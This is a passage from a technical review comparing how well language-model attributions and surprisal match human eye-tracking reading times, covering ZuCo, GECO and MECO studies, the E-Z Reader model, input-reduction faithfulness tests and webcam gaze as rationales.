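Mouratidi and Poesio also tested attributions against a baseline built from the text. They used regression to predict reading measures from word length, frequency, whether a word is a function word, and surprisal, which is higher the less probability a language model gives the word in its context. Then they added the attribution and checked the predictions on a held-out fifth of the data. All three BERT attributions improved the predictions significantly, and attention flow brought R² to about .5. For Llama, raw attention and saliency also helped. This is a fairer test than a correlation alone, because an attribution that only tracks word length would not improve on the baseline. But both gaze and attributions were again shares of a sentence's total, and the baseline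 did not include sentence length, so some of the improvement may come from sentence length.

Researchers also use reading times to study a model's internal computation without producing attributions. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) predicted reading times in two other corpora, Provo and MECO, directly from the vectors in each layer, with controls for standard properties of words. In English, early layers predicted first fixations and gaze duration better than surprisal did, but surprisal was often as good or better for total reading time. How the two compared varied across the five languages tested. The English results agree with the finding that early attention matches gaze best, and suggest that the match may be strongest when a reader first looks at a word. GECO and ZuCo studies that use only total reading time would not detect this difference.

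Riccio and Maturo (2026) applied the strictest controls in *The Depth of a Prediction*, a study of eight English corpora including GECO and ZuCo. They asked whether people read a word more slowly when a model's probability for it stabilizes only in late layers. To test this, they tracked each word's surprisal from layer to layer and defined its "resolution depth" as the average position of the changes. They then measured how much resolution depth improved predictions of reading times on unseen text, beyond what length, frequency, surprisal and several other controls already provided. The improvement disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers or used untrained networks.

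Across all corpora and ten models, the gain was statistically significant but tiny, at about 2 percent of the gain from surprisal. On GECO, the largest of the eight corpora, it was close to zero for nine of the ten models. GECO's small number of readers does not seem to be the reason, because the gains for two GPT-2 models on another corpus, OneStop, persisted when Riccio and Maturo cut the data to three or four readers per word. Resolution depth is not an attribution, so the result does not show that BERT's saliency would fail the same test. But the test could be applied to saliency with little change, and it would measure how much of the .54 and .68 remains after controlling for length, frequency and surprisal.

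## A ZuCo experiment that measured both gaze agreement and faithfulness

Those comparisons measure how closely an attribution resembles reading. They leave open whether the words it ranks highest had much effect on the model's output. Brandl and colleagues tested both on ZuCo 1.0, using the film reviews and the Wikipedia sentences that people searched for a relation. (The conference proceedings list Oliver Eberle, an equal contributor, as first author.) They computed the Spearman correlation between people's total reading times and word scores from four kinds of source:

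| Source | How it scores a word |
|---|---|
| BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa and T5 | Attention flow, or average attention in the last layer |
| Two small networks, one convolutional and one with a single self-attention layer | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| E-Z Reader, a simulation of eye movements | Predicted gaze |
| Word frequency in the British National Corpus | The rarer the word, the higher the score |

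T5 is a transformer that processes a text with one stack of layers and generates its answer with another. The small networks were trained only to classify sentiment or relations, without the transformers' earlier training on huge amounts of general text. For relevance propagation, Brandl and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best match with gaze. The last two sources contain no information about any of the networks and serve as baselines.

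### The E-Z Reader

Psychologists have been developing the E-Z Reader model since 1998 to explain when and where the eyes move during reading. In the version that Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner (2012) describe in *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks*, readers attend to one word at a time and identify it in two stages. The first, the familiarity check, ends when the reader is about to recognise the word, and the brain then starts preparing an eye movement to the next one. In the second, the reader retrieves the word's meaning, after which attention moves on. Preparing an eye movement takes about 150 milliseconds, so starting before the second stage saves time.

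The familiarity check lasts, on average,

t = 104 − 3.5 ln(frequency) − 39 × predictability

milliseconds, where frequency is the number of occurrences per million words and predictability is the share of people who can guess the word from the text before it. A word that occurs once per million words and that nobody can guess takes 104 milliseconds, and one that occurs a thousand times takes 80. The simulation also sets t to zero in a proportion of runs equal to the predictability, as if the reader had guessed the word.

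Word length enters the formula only through the letters' average distance from the point of fixation. The formula multiplies t by 1.15 to the power of that distance, because the eye sees letters less sharply away from that point. If the eyes land in the middle of the word, the 104 milliseconds become 114 for a three-letter word and 142 for a nine-letter one.

The reader skips the next word if the familiarity check on it finishes within about the first 125 milliseconds of preparing an eye movement, while the brain can still cancel that movement. The eyes then head for the word after it. Regressions happen when the reader cannot fit a word into the sentence, or does so too slowly. The simulation treats outright failure as a chance event with a probability of 1 percent per word and does not explain why it happens. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* calls this kind of gap a widely acknowledged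 shortcoming of both E-Z Reader and its main rival, SWIFT, neither of which can explain how higher-level language processing affects the eyes. In SWIFT, a random timer starts each eye movement, and a difficult word can only delay it (Reichle and Reingold, 2013, *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link*).

The E-Z Reader is useful for benchmarking explanations because it doesn't model meaning. It predicts realistic reading times from word frequency, length and predictability, without representing whether a review is favourable. If an attribution matches gaze no better than the E-Z Reader does, the match may come from these three properties alone.

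### Which scores resembled gaze

E-Z Reader and plain word frequency matched gaze better than the transformers on the film reviews, but not on the Wikipedia sentences. On both tasks, the small networks matched gaze much worse than the transformers' attention flow, even with relevance settings chosen to favour the small networks. Last-layer attention again matched gaze poorly.

The attribution method mattered far more than model size. The larger BERT matched gaze no better than the smaller one, and attention flow gave similar correlations whichever layer it started from.

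Brandl and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the two tasks, with five random starts each, and found that this did not bring the models closer to the gaze of people doing the same task. There was little reason to expect a gain for sentiment, since the people reading the reviews had mostly just read them. The relation search is a better test because everyone had to answer a question about every sentence. But attention flow may not detect the effect of fine-tuning well. If the result is the same from every layer, the early layers probably determine most of it, and fine-tuning usually changes the later layers more.

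### Nouns and unexpected words

An attribution can correlate well with gaze over whole sentences because it separates words like "the" and "of" from the content words, even if it ranks the content words badly. Brandl and colleagues checked this by computing the correlation separately for each of the six most common parts of speech. On the film reviews, attention flow correlated with gaze at only .12 for proper nouns and .16 for both common nouns and verbs. Some drop is inevitable, because nouns differ less from one another in length and frequency than they do from articles. These smaller differences cannot fully explain the drop, since the E-Z Reader's correlations stayed much the same across parts of speech.

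For nouns and verbs, the agreement between attention flow and gaze almost disappears. This is a serious weakness in a benchmark for explanations. Readers can already guess that "the" mattered little when a classifier called a review negative, so an explanation is useful for how it ranks words such as "plot", "actor" and "bored".

The word-frequency baseline has a different problem with names. It scores many of them too high because they are rare in the British National Corpus, but people don't spend correspondingly long on them. Its good fit on prepositions is less impressive than it looks, because it gives them low scores and readers spend little time on them.

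Brandl and colleagues then grouped the words by their probability, which a simple language model estimated from the four preceding words. The transformers matched gaze better on predictable words in both tasks. The E-Z Reader's match with gaze depended less on predictability, and on the film reviews the transformers did better than it only for words with a probability above .03. Most of the transformers' disadvantage on the reviews therefore comes from less predictable words. Such words often carry a reviewer's opinion, so the transformers' attention may be least like human reading on the words that matter most for sentiment.

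### The same 48 sentences read both ways

The 48 Wikipedia sentences that everyone read both for comprehension and in search of a relation separate the effect of the task from that of the text. On these, Brandl and colleagues found the following correlations:

| Scores compared with gaze | Natural reading | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | .69 | .62 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, attention flow | .67 | .61 |
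| RoBERTa, attention flow | .52 | .48 |
| T5, attention flow | .48 | .45 |
| Word frequency | .58 | .49 |
| E-Z Reader | .57 | .53 |
| BERT, last-layer attention | .12 | .12 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, last-layer attention | .15 | .23 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer attention | .09 | .14 |
| T5, last-layer attention | .16 | .20 |
| The same people's natural reading | – | .72 |

The bottom row compares people's reading times in one task with their own times in the other. The correlation is .72, so the ranking of words was similar but far from identical. Nobody measured how well two natural readings of the same sentences would agree, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the task. The reliability of about .89 estimated earlier for ZuCo's averages is probably too high for a comparison within single sentences, and the difference also includes the effects of a second reading on another day. The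 task probably did affect the ranking, but the .72 gives only an upper limit on the size of that effect.

BERT's attention flow correlates at .69 with natural reading, almost as high as the correlation between the two human readings, and at .62 with the relation search. The correlations are also lower in the search for every other attention flow and both baselines. Part of the reason may be noise, because people made fewer fixations when searching, so their average times are less stable. But a noisier standard lowers every correlation by roughly the same proportion, and here the correlations fell by 6 to 10 percent for the attention flows and the E-Z Reader and by 16 percent for word frequency. This suggests that people searching for a relation paid less attention to how rare a word was, although the difference is small for 48 sentences.

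Reichle and colleagues used the E-Z Reader model to simulate a simpler search, in which people scanned sentences for the word "zebra". In the best fit, word frequency had no effect, and the time needed to identify a rare three-letter word fell from 385 milliseconds to 93. A searcher can reject a word that isn't "zebra" without understanding it. People looking for a political affiliation have to understand at least part of the sentence, and their gaze still correlated with word frequency at .49. The relation search therefore seems closer to ordinary reading than to scanning for a word.

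The words people look at can depend on why they are reading. According to *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, three studies in which people read to answer a question found substantial changes in their fixations, particularly before, within and after the passage that held the answer. A correlation over all the words in a sentence can hide such a change, because most of the words are not part of the answer.

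The last-layer results are an exception to the general fall. Fine-tuning raised BERT's last-layer correlation with gaze during the relation search from .12 to .23, but with gaze during natural reading only from .12 to .15. This pattern would be expected if training on a task moves a model's attention towards the words that people doing that task look at. It appears in the layer nearest the output, where attention flow might miss it. But .23 is still a weak correlation, the standard error of an average over 48 sentences is about .03, and a table with this many comparisons will contain some odd values by chance. The result qualifies the finding that fine-tuning made no difference, and is worth testing in a larger experiment.

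### Revealing the most important words first

Brandl and colleagues adapted a procedure called input reduction to test whether the highly ranked words mattered to a model. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced the procedure, which repeatedly deletes the least important word from a text for as long as the model keeps its answer. Brandl and colleagues instead started with no words and added the most important ones first.

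The researchers took a BERT model fine-tuned on the task and hid all the words of a sentence. They then revealed the words one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and recorded the probability that BERT gave to the correct label after each one. If a ranking puts the decisive words first, the probability rises early.

The invented sentence "The plot is unremarkable throughout" shows how this becomes a score. Suppose the correct label is "negative". One ranking starts with "unremarkable", followed by "plot" and "throughout", and the other puts "unremarkable" third. BERT's probabilities, also invented, might be:

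| Words revealed | "Unremarkable" first | "Unremarkable" third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .50 |
| 1 | .90 | .52 |
| 2 | .92 | .55 |
| 3 | .93 | .93 |
| 4 | .94 | .94 |
| 5 | .95 | .95 |

After three words, both rankings have revealed the same text, so the probabilities are equal from there on. The score is the area under the probability curve, with the sentence length scaled to 1. The first ranking scores .88 and the second .73.

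The small networks' relevance scores did best in this test, although they had matched gaze much less well than attention flow had. Attention flow, human gaze and the E-Z Reader were in the middle. The order of the methods was close to the reverse of their order by agreement with gaze, so anyone who had used the gaze benchmark to choose the ranking most useful to BERT would have rejected the best ones.

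Human gaze did comparatively well on the relation sentences, but on the film reviews it did no better than the E-Z Reader, a simulation that does not distinguish praise from criticism. ZuCo's instructions probably explain the difference. People searching for a relation had to find particular words, so their gaze contains information about where the answer is. The review readers' gaze mostly reflects the ordinary effort of reading, which the E-Z Reader already predicts. If so, gaze can help identify the words that decide an answer mainly when readers are looking for that answer.

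### Sparsity and entropy

Brandl and colleagues explain the results by how widely each source spreads importance over a sentence. A sparse attribution gives most of the total to a few words. They measured this with entropy, which for scores p(j) that add up to one is

H = −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j).

Entropy is zero if one word has the whole total and highest if every word has the same share. In the five-word sentence, equal shares give 2.32 bits. The averaged reading times from earlier (.05, .265, 0, .45 and .235) give 1.73 bits. An attribution with .90 on "unremarkable" and .025 on each of the other words gives 0.67 bits. For the real sentences, Brandl and colleagues report that equal shares give an average entropy of 4.09 bits, which corresponds to about 17 words with the same score.

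The small networks had lower entropy, while attention flow, gaze and the E-Z Reader spread importance more evenly. Brandl and colleagues conclude that sparser scores are more faithful, and describe a trade-off between this sparsity and faithfulness and agreement with gaze. In their account, a small network that has learned only sentiment can concentrate on the few words that reveal it. General reading shapes how people weigh words, and general text prediction does the same for pre-trained transformers, so both still give weight to words that the task does not require. They call these strategies "suboptimal" for the task.

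This is plausible for the relation search, where gaze stayed close to natural reading despite a clear task. It fits the film reviews less well, because people who are only reading are not using any strategy, optimal or not, to classify sentiment.

The link between sparsity and test results is also weaker than it seems, because the input-reduction test uses only how an attribution ranks the words. Squaring the five reading-time shares and rescaling them to add up to one lowers their entropy from 1.73 to 1.39 bits but leaves the ranking unchanged. The test result and the Spearman correlation with gaze would therefore stay the same, so low entropy cannot itself improve either. Among the few methods that Brandl and colleagues compared, the sparser ones also happened to rank the words better, perhaps because both sparsity and the better ranking result from training on a single task.

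Averaging over readers also makes gaze look less sparse. In the worked example, the entropy is 1.54 bits for reader A's shares and 1.74 for reader B's, an average of 1.64, but the entropy of their averaged shares is 1.73. Averaging spreads the shares out because people concentrate on somewhat different words, and the result is never sparser than the individual readers are on average. With 12 readers, this may explain some of the difference between gaze and the small networks. Computing each reader's entropy before averaging would show how much.

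### A ranking from one model, tested on another

The test fed words to a fine-tuned BERT, but the relevance scores that did best came from the two small networks. Their success shows that the words those networks relied on are also informative to BERT, but not that the scores accurately describe the small networks' own computation. Testing that would require feeding the words to the small networks. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) similarly warns that results from a separate evaluation model may provide little evidence about faithfulness to the model that performs the task.

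The same applies to gaze and the E-Z Reader, which do not explain any of the networks. Brandl and colleagues describe them as moderately faithful, but the test can only measure how useful their ranking of words is to BERT. "Informative" would be more accurate than "faithful" for most of the sources.

Using the correct label also conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes. If BERT classifies a negative review as positive because of the word "unforgettable", a faithful attribution should rank that word first, but revealing it would lower the probability of the correct label and therefore the attribution's score. Recording the probability of the label BERT predicted would avoid this problem. The sufficiency measure that Hase and colleagues use does this by comparing the model's confidence in its original prediction before and after most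 of the words are removed.

Another problem is that the partial sentences are unlike BERT's training data. Its pre-training hid only a few words per passage, and its fine-tuning used complete sentences, but early in the test it receives one or two words surrounded by gaps. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. If the only word is hidden, the model has not been trained on such an input, so its output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) likewise finds it unclear whether tests of this kind measure how informative the words are or how well a model handles unnatural input.

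Models can also give confident answers to fragments that mean nothing to people. Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model, an older system that answers questions about a passage, gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from .78 to .91. When crowd workers answered shortened questions from the same dataset, their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. A word that raises BERT's probability early may therefore have an outsized effect in isolation without mattering in the full sentence.

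Fragments may even favour the small networks. In "This film is never boring", BERT may rely on "never" and "boring" together, but whichever word is revealed first, BERT has to classify the fragment without the other. Revealing words one at a time favours a ranking of words that are informative by themselves, and a small network trained from scratch is more likely to depend on such words. Feng and colleagues also found that deleting a single word can sharply change the importance of the remaining words, whereas Brandl and colleagues' test uses one fixed ranking throughout.

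Hase and colleagues propose making the unfamiliar input familiar by showing the model each text twice during fine-tuning, once complete and once with most of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets but made the models much more robust to missing words. Repeating Brandl and colleagues' test on a BERT trained this way would show whether the small networks still score higher than it.

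One comparison in the experiment avoids the mismatch between models, because attention flow computed from BERT is an explanation of BERT. A ranking of words taken from a different, much smaller network still raised BERT's probability of the correct label faster than attention flow did. The partial sentences and the use of the correct label may have contributed to that result, so it does not prove that attention flow is unfaithful. But although attention flow was among the methods that agreed best with gaze, it was worse than the smaller network's ranking at finding the words BERT responded to most.

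## Giving the model the reader's task, and comparing reader by reader

Unlike attention flow, a gradient depends on which answer a researcher wants to explain, and Wu and colleagues used this to give language models the same kinds of task as ZuCo's readers. They objected that masked-word saliency runs a model once for every token in a sentence, with that token hidden, while a person sees the whole sentence. The model also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which may make the gradients uninformative. A model that classifies a complete sentence needs only one pass and chooses among a few answers.

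### Gradients for the reader's task

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models to sort film reviews into three classes and Wikipedia sentences into nine relations, using about 5,200 and 900 sentences from outside ZuCo. They then computed a score for each token of the ZuCo sentences:

m(j) = ‖∂f(c) / ∂x(j)‖₁,

where f(c) is the model's score for the correct class, x(j) is the input vector of token j, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They summed the scores of a word's pieces, divided by the sentence total and compared the result with relative fixation duration. The table gives the average ρ, with standard errors of about .01.

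| Model | Reviews, fine-tuned | Reviews, pre-trained only | Reviews, random weights | Relations, fine-tuned | Relations, pre-trained only | Relations, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | .61 | .55 | .24 | .53 | .51 | .08 |
| BERT large | .57 | .59 | .22 | .52 | .47 | .07 |
| DistilBERT | .53 | .52 | .21 | .45 | .49 | .09 |
| RoBERTa | .47 | .45 | .04 | .42 | .37 | .04 |
| GPT-2 base | .49 | .40 | .20 | .46 | .37 | .16 |
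| GPT-2 large | .55 | .48 | .19 | .52 | .45 | .16 |
| OPT | .43 | .42 | .15 | .50 | .42 | .14 |

In Wu and colleagues' results, fine-tuning the model on the reader's task raised ρ by an average of .03 for the reviews and .05 for the relations, and lowered it in two cases. General pre-training raised ρ by more than .30 on both tasks. Matching the task therefore had a small effect, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it plays a crucial role.

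The pre-trained models had no way of representing the task. In the software that Wu and colleagues used, the output layer normally has random weights until someone trains it, so a pre-trained BERT's score for "negative" is an arbitrary number. The gradient of that number still correlated with gaze at .55, so most of the .61 correlation probably reflects what BERT learned about words in general rather than sentiment.

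The models' tasks also matched the readers' tasks only loosely. Readers rated few of the reviews, and in the relation search they answered yes or no, whereas the models chose among nine relations. BERT base classified 75 percent of the reviews correctly but only 58 percent of the relation sentences. Because the gradients are for the correct class, the scores for about four in ten relation sentences concern an answer that BERT did not give.

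Wu and colleagues did not compute masked-word saliency on the same sentences, so nobody knows whether their method matches gaze better than the one they criticised, and the available figures give no reason to think so. Hollenstein and Beinborn's masked-word saliency reached .68 on a mixture of film reviews and comprehension sentences. Mouratidi and Poesio got .53 for the relation search, the same as the fine-tuned BERT base in the table, by using a BERT without fine-tuning and averaging its gradients with each token in turn as the target.

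### Why an untrained network matches at all

BERT's gradients correlated with gaze at .24 on the reviews before any training. Wu and colleagues do not explain this, but one likely cause is that the gradients were summed over the pieces of long words. The three models that use BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens all scored between .21 and .24, while RoBERTa scored .04. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it should split fewer words.

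However, GPT-2 and OPT share RoBERTa's vocabulary and scored between .15 and .20, so something besides the number of pieces must contribute to their scores. It may be word position, because these two models classify from the last token and RoBERTa from the first, and reading times also vary with a word's place in the sentence.

### Why fine-tuning made no difference to attention flow

Brandl and colleagues had found that fine-tuning BERT did not change how well it matched the same readers, perhaps because attention flow depends mostly on the early layers. The gradient of a class score, by contrast, also passes through the classification layer, which fine-tuning trains from scratch. The two teams also merged word pieces by different rules. Brandl and colleagues joined the sentences before computing ρ, while Wu and colleagues computed ρ for each sentence and took the average.

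The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In Wu and colleagues' results, fine-tuning the two sizes of BERT that both teams tested changed the correlations by +.06 and −.02 on the reviews and by +.02 and +.05 on the relations. The standard errors seem to cover only variation between sentences, so some of these changes might not recur in a second training run.

*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* gives better support for matching the task. People read a passage to answer a question they already had in mind, and the attention weights of transformers optimised for the same task predicted their reading time on each word. Mouratidi and Poesio described the task in instructions to the models, but this was not enough, as BERT's attention flow still matched the relation search less well than reading for comprehension (.62 against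 .74). However, neither BERT nor the version of Llama they used had been trained to follow instructions.

Wu and colleagues suggest extending ZuCo with natural readings of the task sentences. ZuCo 1.0's readers already read 48 sentences both naturally and for the task, and these would allow a first test with gradients.

### Averaged gaze and single readers

Wu and colleagues also compared the models with one reader at a time. For the fine-tuned BERT base on film reviews, the correlations with individual readers ranged from .28 to .51 and averaged .41, compared with .61 for the averaged gaze of all 12 readers. On the relation search, the individual correlations averaged .34, compared with .53 for the averaged gaze. They think this is partly because averaging gives a more robust signal and partly because the models resemble average human processing more than any individual's habits.

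The first reason may be enough. Suppose any two readers' times correlate at r, and an attribution correlates with each reader at c. Its expected correlation with the average of k readers is

C = c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

With c = .41 and k = 12, the formula gives the observed .61 if r is about .40, almost the same as the .41 estimated earlier for two readers of GECO. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it only approximates an average of ρ over sentences. Any attribution would gain as much from averaging these readers, whether or not it especially resembled the average reader.

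The same r sets a noise ceiling, the highest score that an attribution could reach against imperfect data. An attribution that reproduced the readers' shared pattern perfectly would correlate at only √.40 = .63 with a single reader, and at .94 with the average of 12. BERT's .41 and .61 are both about 65 percent of their ceilings, so the match is equally good in both cases. Noise accounts for more than half of the gap between .41 and 1, but for little of the gap between .61 and 1.

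Other people's eye movements predict a reader's better than BERT does. *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information* (Ikhwantri, 2024) compared each ZuCo reader with the average of the rest. On film reviews, Kendall's τ was .62 for the number of fixations on a word and .54 for gaze duration. Since τ is usually lower than ρ on the same data, the gap between BERT's .41 and human agreement is probably larger than it looks, although these measures differ from total reading time.

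Averaging also removes real differences between readers. If half of them linger on "plot" and half on "unremarkable", the average gives both words a high score, and an attribution that highlights both will match the average better than any individual reader. The formula above treats such habits as noise. On the film reviews, one reader had the highest correlation with each of the seven models and another had the lowest. For BERT base these two differ by .23, which is too much for chance over 400 sentences, so the cause must be either how the two people read or how cleanly the eye tracker recorded it.

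Ability at the task does not seem to explain the differences. Wu and colleagues found no link between a reader's accuracy and how closely that reader matched a model, and the rank correlation calculated from their figures for BERT base on the reviews is about −.04. The evidence is weak, because with 12 readers a correlation has to reach about .59 to be statistically significant, and each reader's accuracy is based on fewer than 50 film ratings. In the relation search, nearly everyone scored above 90 percent, so there was little difference in accuracy to compare.

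### Fluent readers match less well

*Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022) used more readers, from GECO and MECO. In MECO, native speakers of 13 languages read encyclopedia-style texts in their own language and in English. For each reader, the study correlated relative fixation duration with first-layer attention in three multilingual models. For multilingual BERT on GECO, the correlations were .26 for the English monolinguals, .26 for the bilinguals reading Dutch and .29 for the bilinguals reading English. These correlations are low partly because they were computed on single readers.

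People who skipped more words matched the model less well. Across MECO's readers, the correlation between skipping rate and match was −.41 in the native language and −.34 in English. People with larger English vocabularies also matched the model less well when reading English (−.42). On the English texts, the match was .26 for native speakers and between .30 and .34 for every group of learners. Age and gender made no meaningful difference, but almost all the readers were students.

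Brandl and Hollenstein's explanation is that skilled readers skip more words and read less thoroughly. Skipped words tie at zero, but the ties alone barely limit the correlation. If 38 percent of the words tie at zero, as they would for an average GECO monolingual who never went back to a skipped word, ρ can still reach .97. Skipping probably lowers the match by making the gaze record noisier, since whether the eyes land on a particular short word is partly luck. Learners fixate more words, so their reading times should be steadier and the highest achievable correlation should be higher. The same attribution could then score higher against learners' gaze without being any closer to how they read.

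### Four attribution methods on the readers' tasks

Ikhwantri, Putra and colleagues (2023), in *Looking deep in the eyes*, also trained models on the readers' tasks, and compared four attribution methods. One of them, LIME, removes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. They measured the distance from gaze with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a lower figure means a closer match. Ikhwantri's thesis, which covers the same study, gives these distances between BERT's attributions and the number of fixations on each word:

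| Method | Film reviews | Relations | Questions about Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Attention | 1.39 | 3.00 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 4.03 | 2.83 | – |

Attention was closest to gaze on the questions, where the model had to find the answer within a sentence. Yet it hardly distinguished the answer from the rest, averaging .061 for words in the answer and .060 for the others. Human fixations averaged .070 and .059, and gradient saliency averaged .135 and .048. Attention probably did well because it was spread almost evenly and gaze was also spread fairly evenly. Gradient saliency scored worse because it picked out the answer more sharply than people did.

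Ikhwantri also checked whether models answer correctly more often when their attributions are close to gaze. This held for an LSTM's gradients on the relation sentences, where the average distance from gaze was 1.77 for right answers and 2.63 for wrong ones. The pattern was reversed for a convolutional network on the reviews (0.81 for right answers and 0.62 for wrong ones), and BERT showed no difference on the reviews. These results give no reason to expect a general link, though the test sets were small, at 45 reviews and 55 relation sentences.

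### Why early words gain credit in left-to-right models

In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-2 large scored .52 on the relation search, close to BERT, whereas the saliency of Llama 3.1 reached only .18 on the same task in Mouratidi and Poesio's test. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams computed one score per word.

Suppose every token in "The plot is unremarkable throughout" spreads its attention evenly over itself and the earlier tokens, the only ones a decoder can use. "The" then receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 units of attention, or 46 percent of the total, and "throughout" receives 0.20. The correlation (ρ) between the attention each token receives and the readers' averaged shares is −.30, although the attention doesn't depend on the words. Real decoders also tend to put extra attention on the first token, whatever it is.

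Researchers can correct for the advantage earlier words get from their position by multiplying each attention weight by the number of tokens visible from the position it comes from, then averaging over the positions that can attend to the word. Uniform attention then gives every word the same score. The extra attention on the first token needs a separate correction.

Gradients have a similar bias if researchers average them over every predicted token, as Mouratidi and Poesio did, because each token can affect only the predictions after it, so the last token affects none. Wu and colleagues used a single output at the end of the sentence, which every token can influence. Llama also differs from GPT-2 in size and training, so only a test of both methods on the same decoder would show how much the bias matters. Mouratidi and Poesio also found that Llama's scores were more closely related to surprisal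 than to word length or frequency, while for BERT surprisal mattered least.

The backward direction of a decoder's attention can also be useful, since regressions go backwards too. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the attention between pairs of words to predict how often 52 people looked back from one word to another. They tested models of about seven billion parameters from the Qwen2, DeepSeek and Mistral families on articles not used for fitting. Although all the models were given only text, versions with additional training on images predicted regressions slightly better for Qwen2 and DeepSeek, but not for Mistral. The fitted predictor learns from the gaze data how to combine the attention heads, so a good prediction doesn't mean that the raw weights resemble reading.

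For the chatbot answers in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, most decoders matched gaze best in their middle and upper layers, whereas BERT matched it best in its first. Llama 3 and 3.1 matched gaze less well than Llama 2, and training Llama 3.1 to follow instructions or to rate answers generally lowered its match further. Models that rate answers matched gaze better when they received the question along with the answer, as the readers had. At most three people read each answer, so if they agreed with one another as well as ZuCo's readers, the noise ceiling would be only about .82. The noise lowers every model's score without favouring any.

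### Larger models and reading times

Model size has had a more consistent effect on how well surprisal predicts reading times. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal. Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times better, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) recounts. But Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested five GPT-Neo and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times and found that the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times.

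The larger models underestimated reading times for names in particular. Oh and Schuler suspect that these models memorise sequences from their training text. If a rare surname appears often in similar training passages, a model may predict it easily, while a reader meeting it for the first time slows down. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) supports this account with results from four model families and four corpora. The effect of size was strongest for the rarest words, which larger models predicted too accurately. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* raises the possibility that the pattern depends on genre, in which case the same models could rank differently on GECO's novel and ZuCo's encyclopedia sentences.

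The poor fit may be limited to a large model's final output. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, computed next-word probabilities from the inner layers. They found that larger models' inner-layer probabilities fit reading data as well as or better than smaller models' probabilities. Earlier layers fit gaze durations best, and later layers fit slower responses, such as a brain signal about 400 milliseconds after a word.

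Some studies of internal values favour larger models. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion for both reading behaviour and brain activity in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, according to Nastase (2025) in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*. Nastase adds that instruction tuning brought no similar benefit. But larger models have longer vectors and usually more attention heads, which give a regression more predictors to fit. When *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) controlled for vector length, larger models predicted reading times worse than smaller ones.

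## Gaze compared with words that people marked as reasons

Researchers who want a human standard for attributions usually use rationales, the words that annotators mark as the reason for an answer. Rationales are slow to collect and depend on the instructions that annotators receive. They also vary between annotators, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes.

*WebQAmGaze* (Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues, 2023) proposed getting the same information from gaze. Someone searching a text for an answer should look longer at the words that supply it, so an ordinary webcam might record a rationale while the person reads. The study used short Wikipedia paragraphs from XQuAD, a multilingual question set with the answer marked in each text. Participants saw the question first, as in ZuCo's relation search, pressed the space bar as soon as they found the answer, and then typed it.

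The recordings are much rougher than those of GECO or ZuCo. A typical webcam captured about 25 images a second, and its estimate of where a person was looking was off by roughly 100 pixels. On the same screen, "in" is 48 pixels wide and "competitive" 150, so this error can move a fixation to another word or line. Averaging over readers partly corrects for this. For nine texts that other people had read with laboratory eye trackers, the webcam and laboratory measurements of relative fixation duration correlated at between .35 and .76. The lowest correlation came from a text with only four webcam readers.

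Ribeiro and colleagues kept 353 of 600 participants, excluding the others mainly for answering fewer than half of the questions correctly. Their evidence that gaze can substitute for rationales was indirect. A classifier that received only gaze measures predicted whether a searcher's answer was correct with an F1 score of .68, against .56 for guessing. But the share of reading time spent on the marked answer did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People who answered correctly were mostly quicker (23 seconds a text, against 29), and predicting success from speed does not show that gaze can identify the words a person used.

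### Recovering the marked answer

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) tested the idea directly in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*. For the searches in English, Spanish and German, they averaged each word's relative fixation duration over the readers and measured how well these averages separated the marked answer from the rest of the text.

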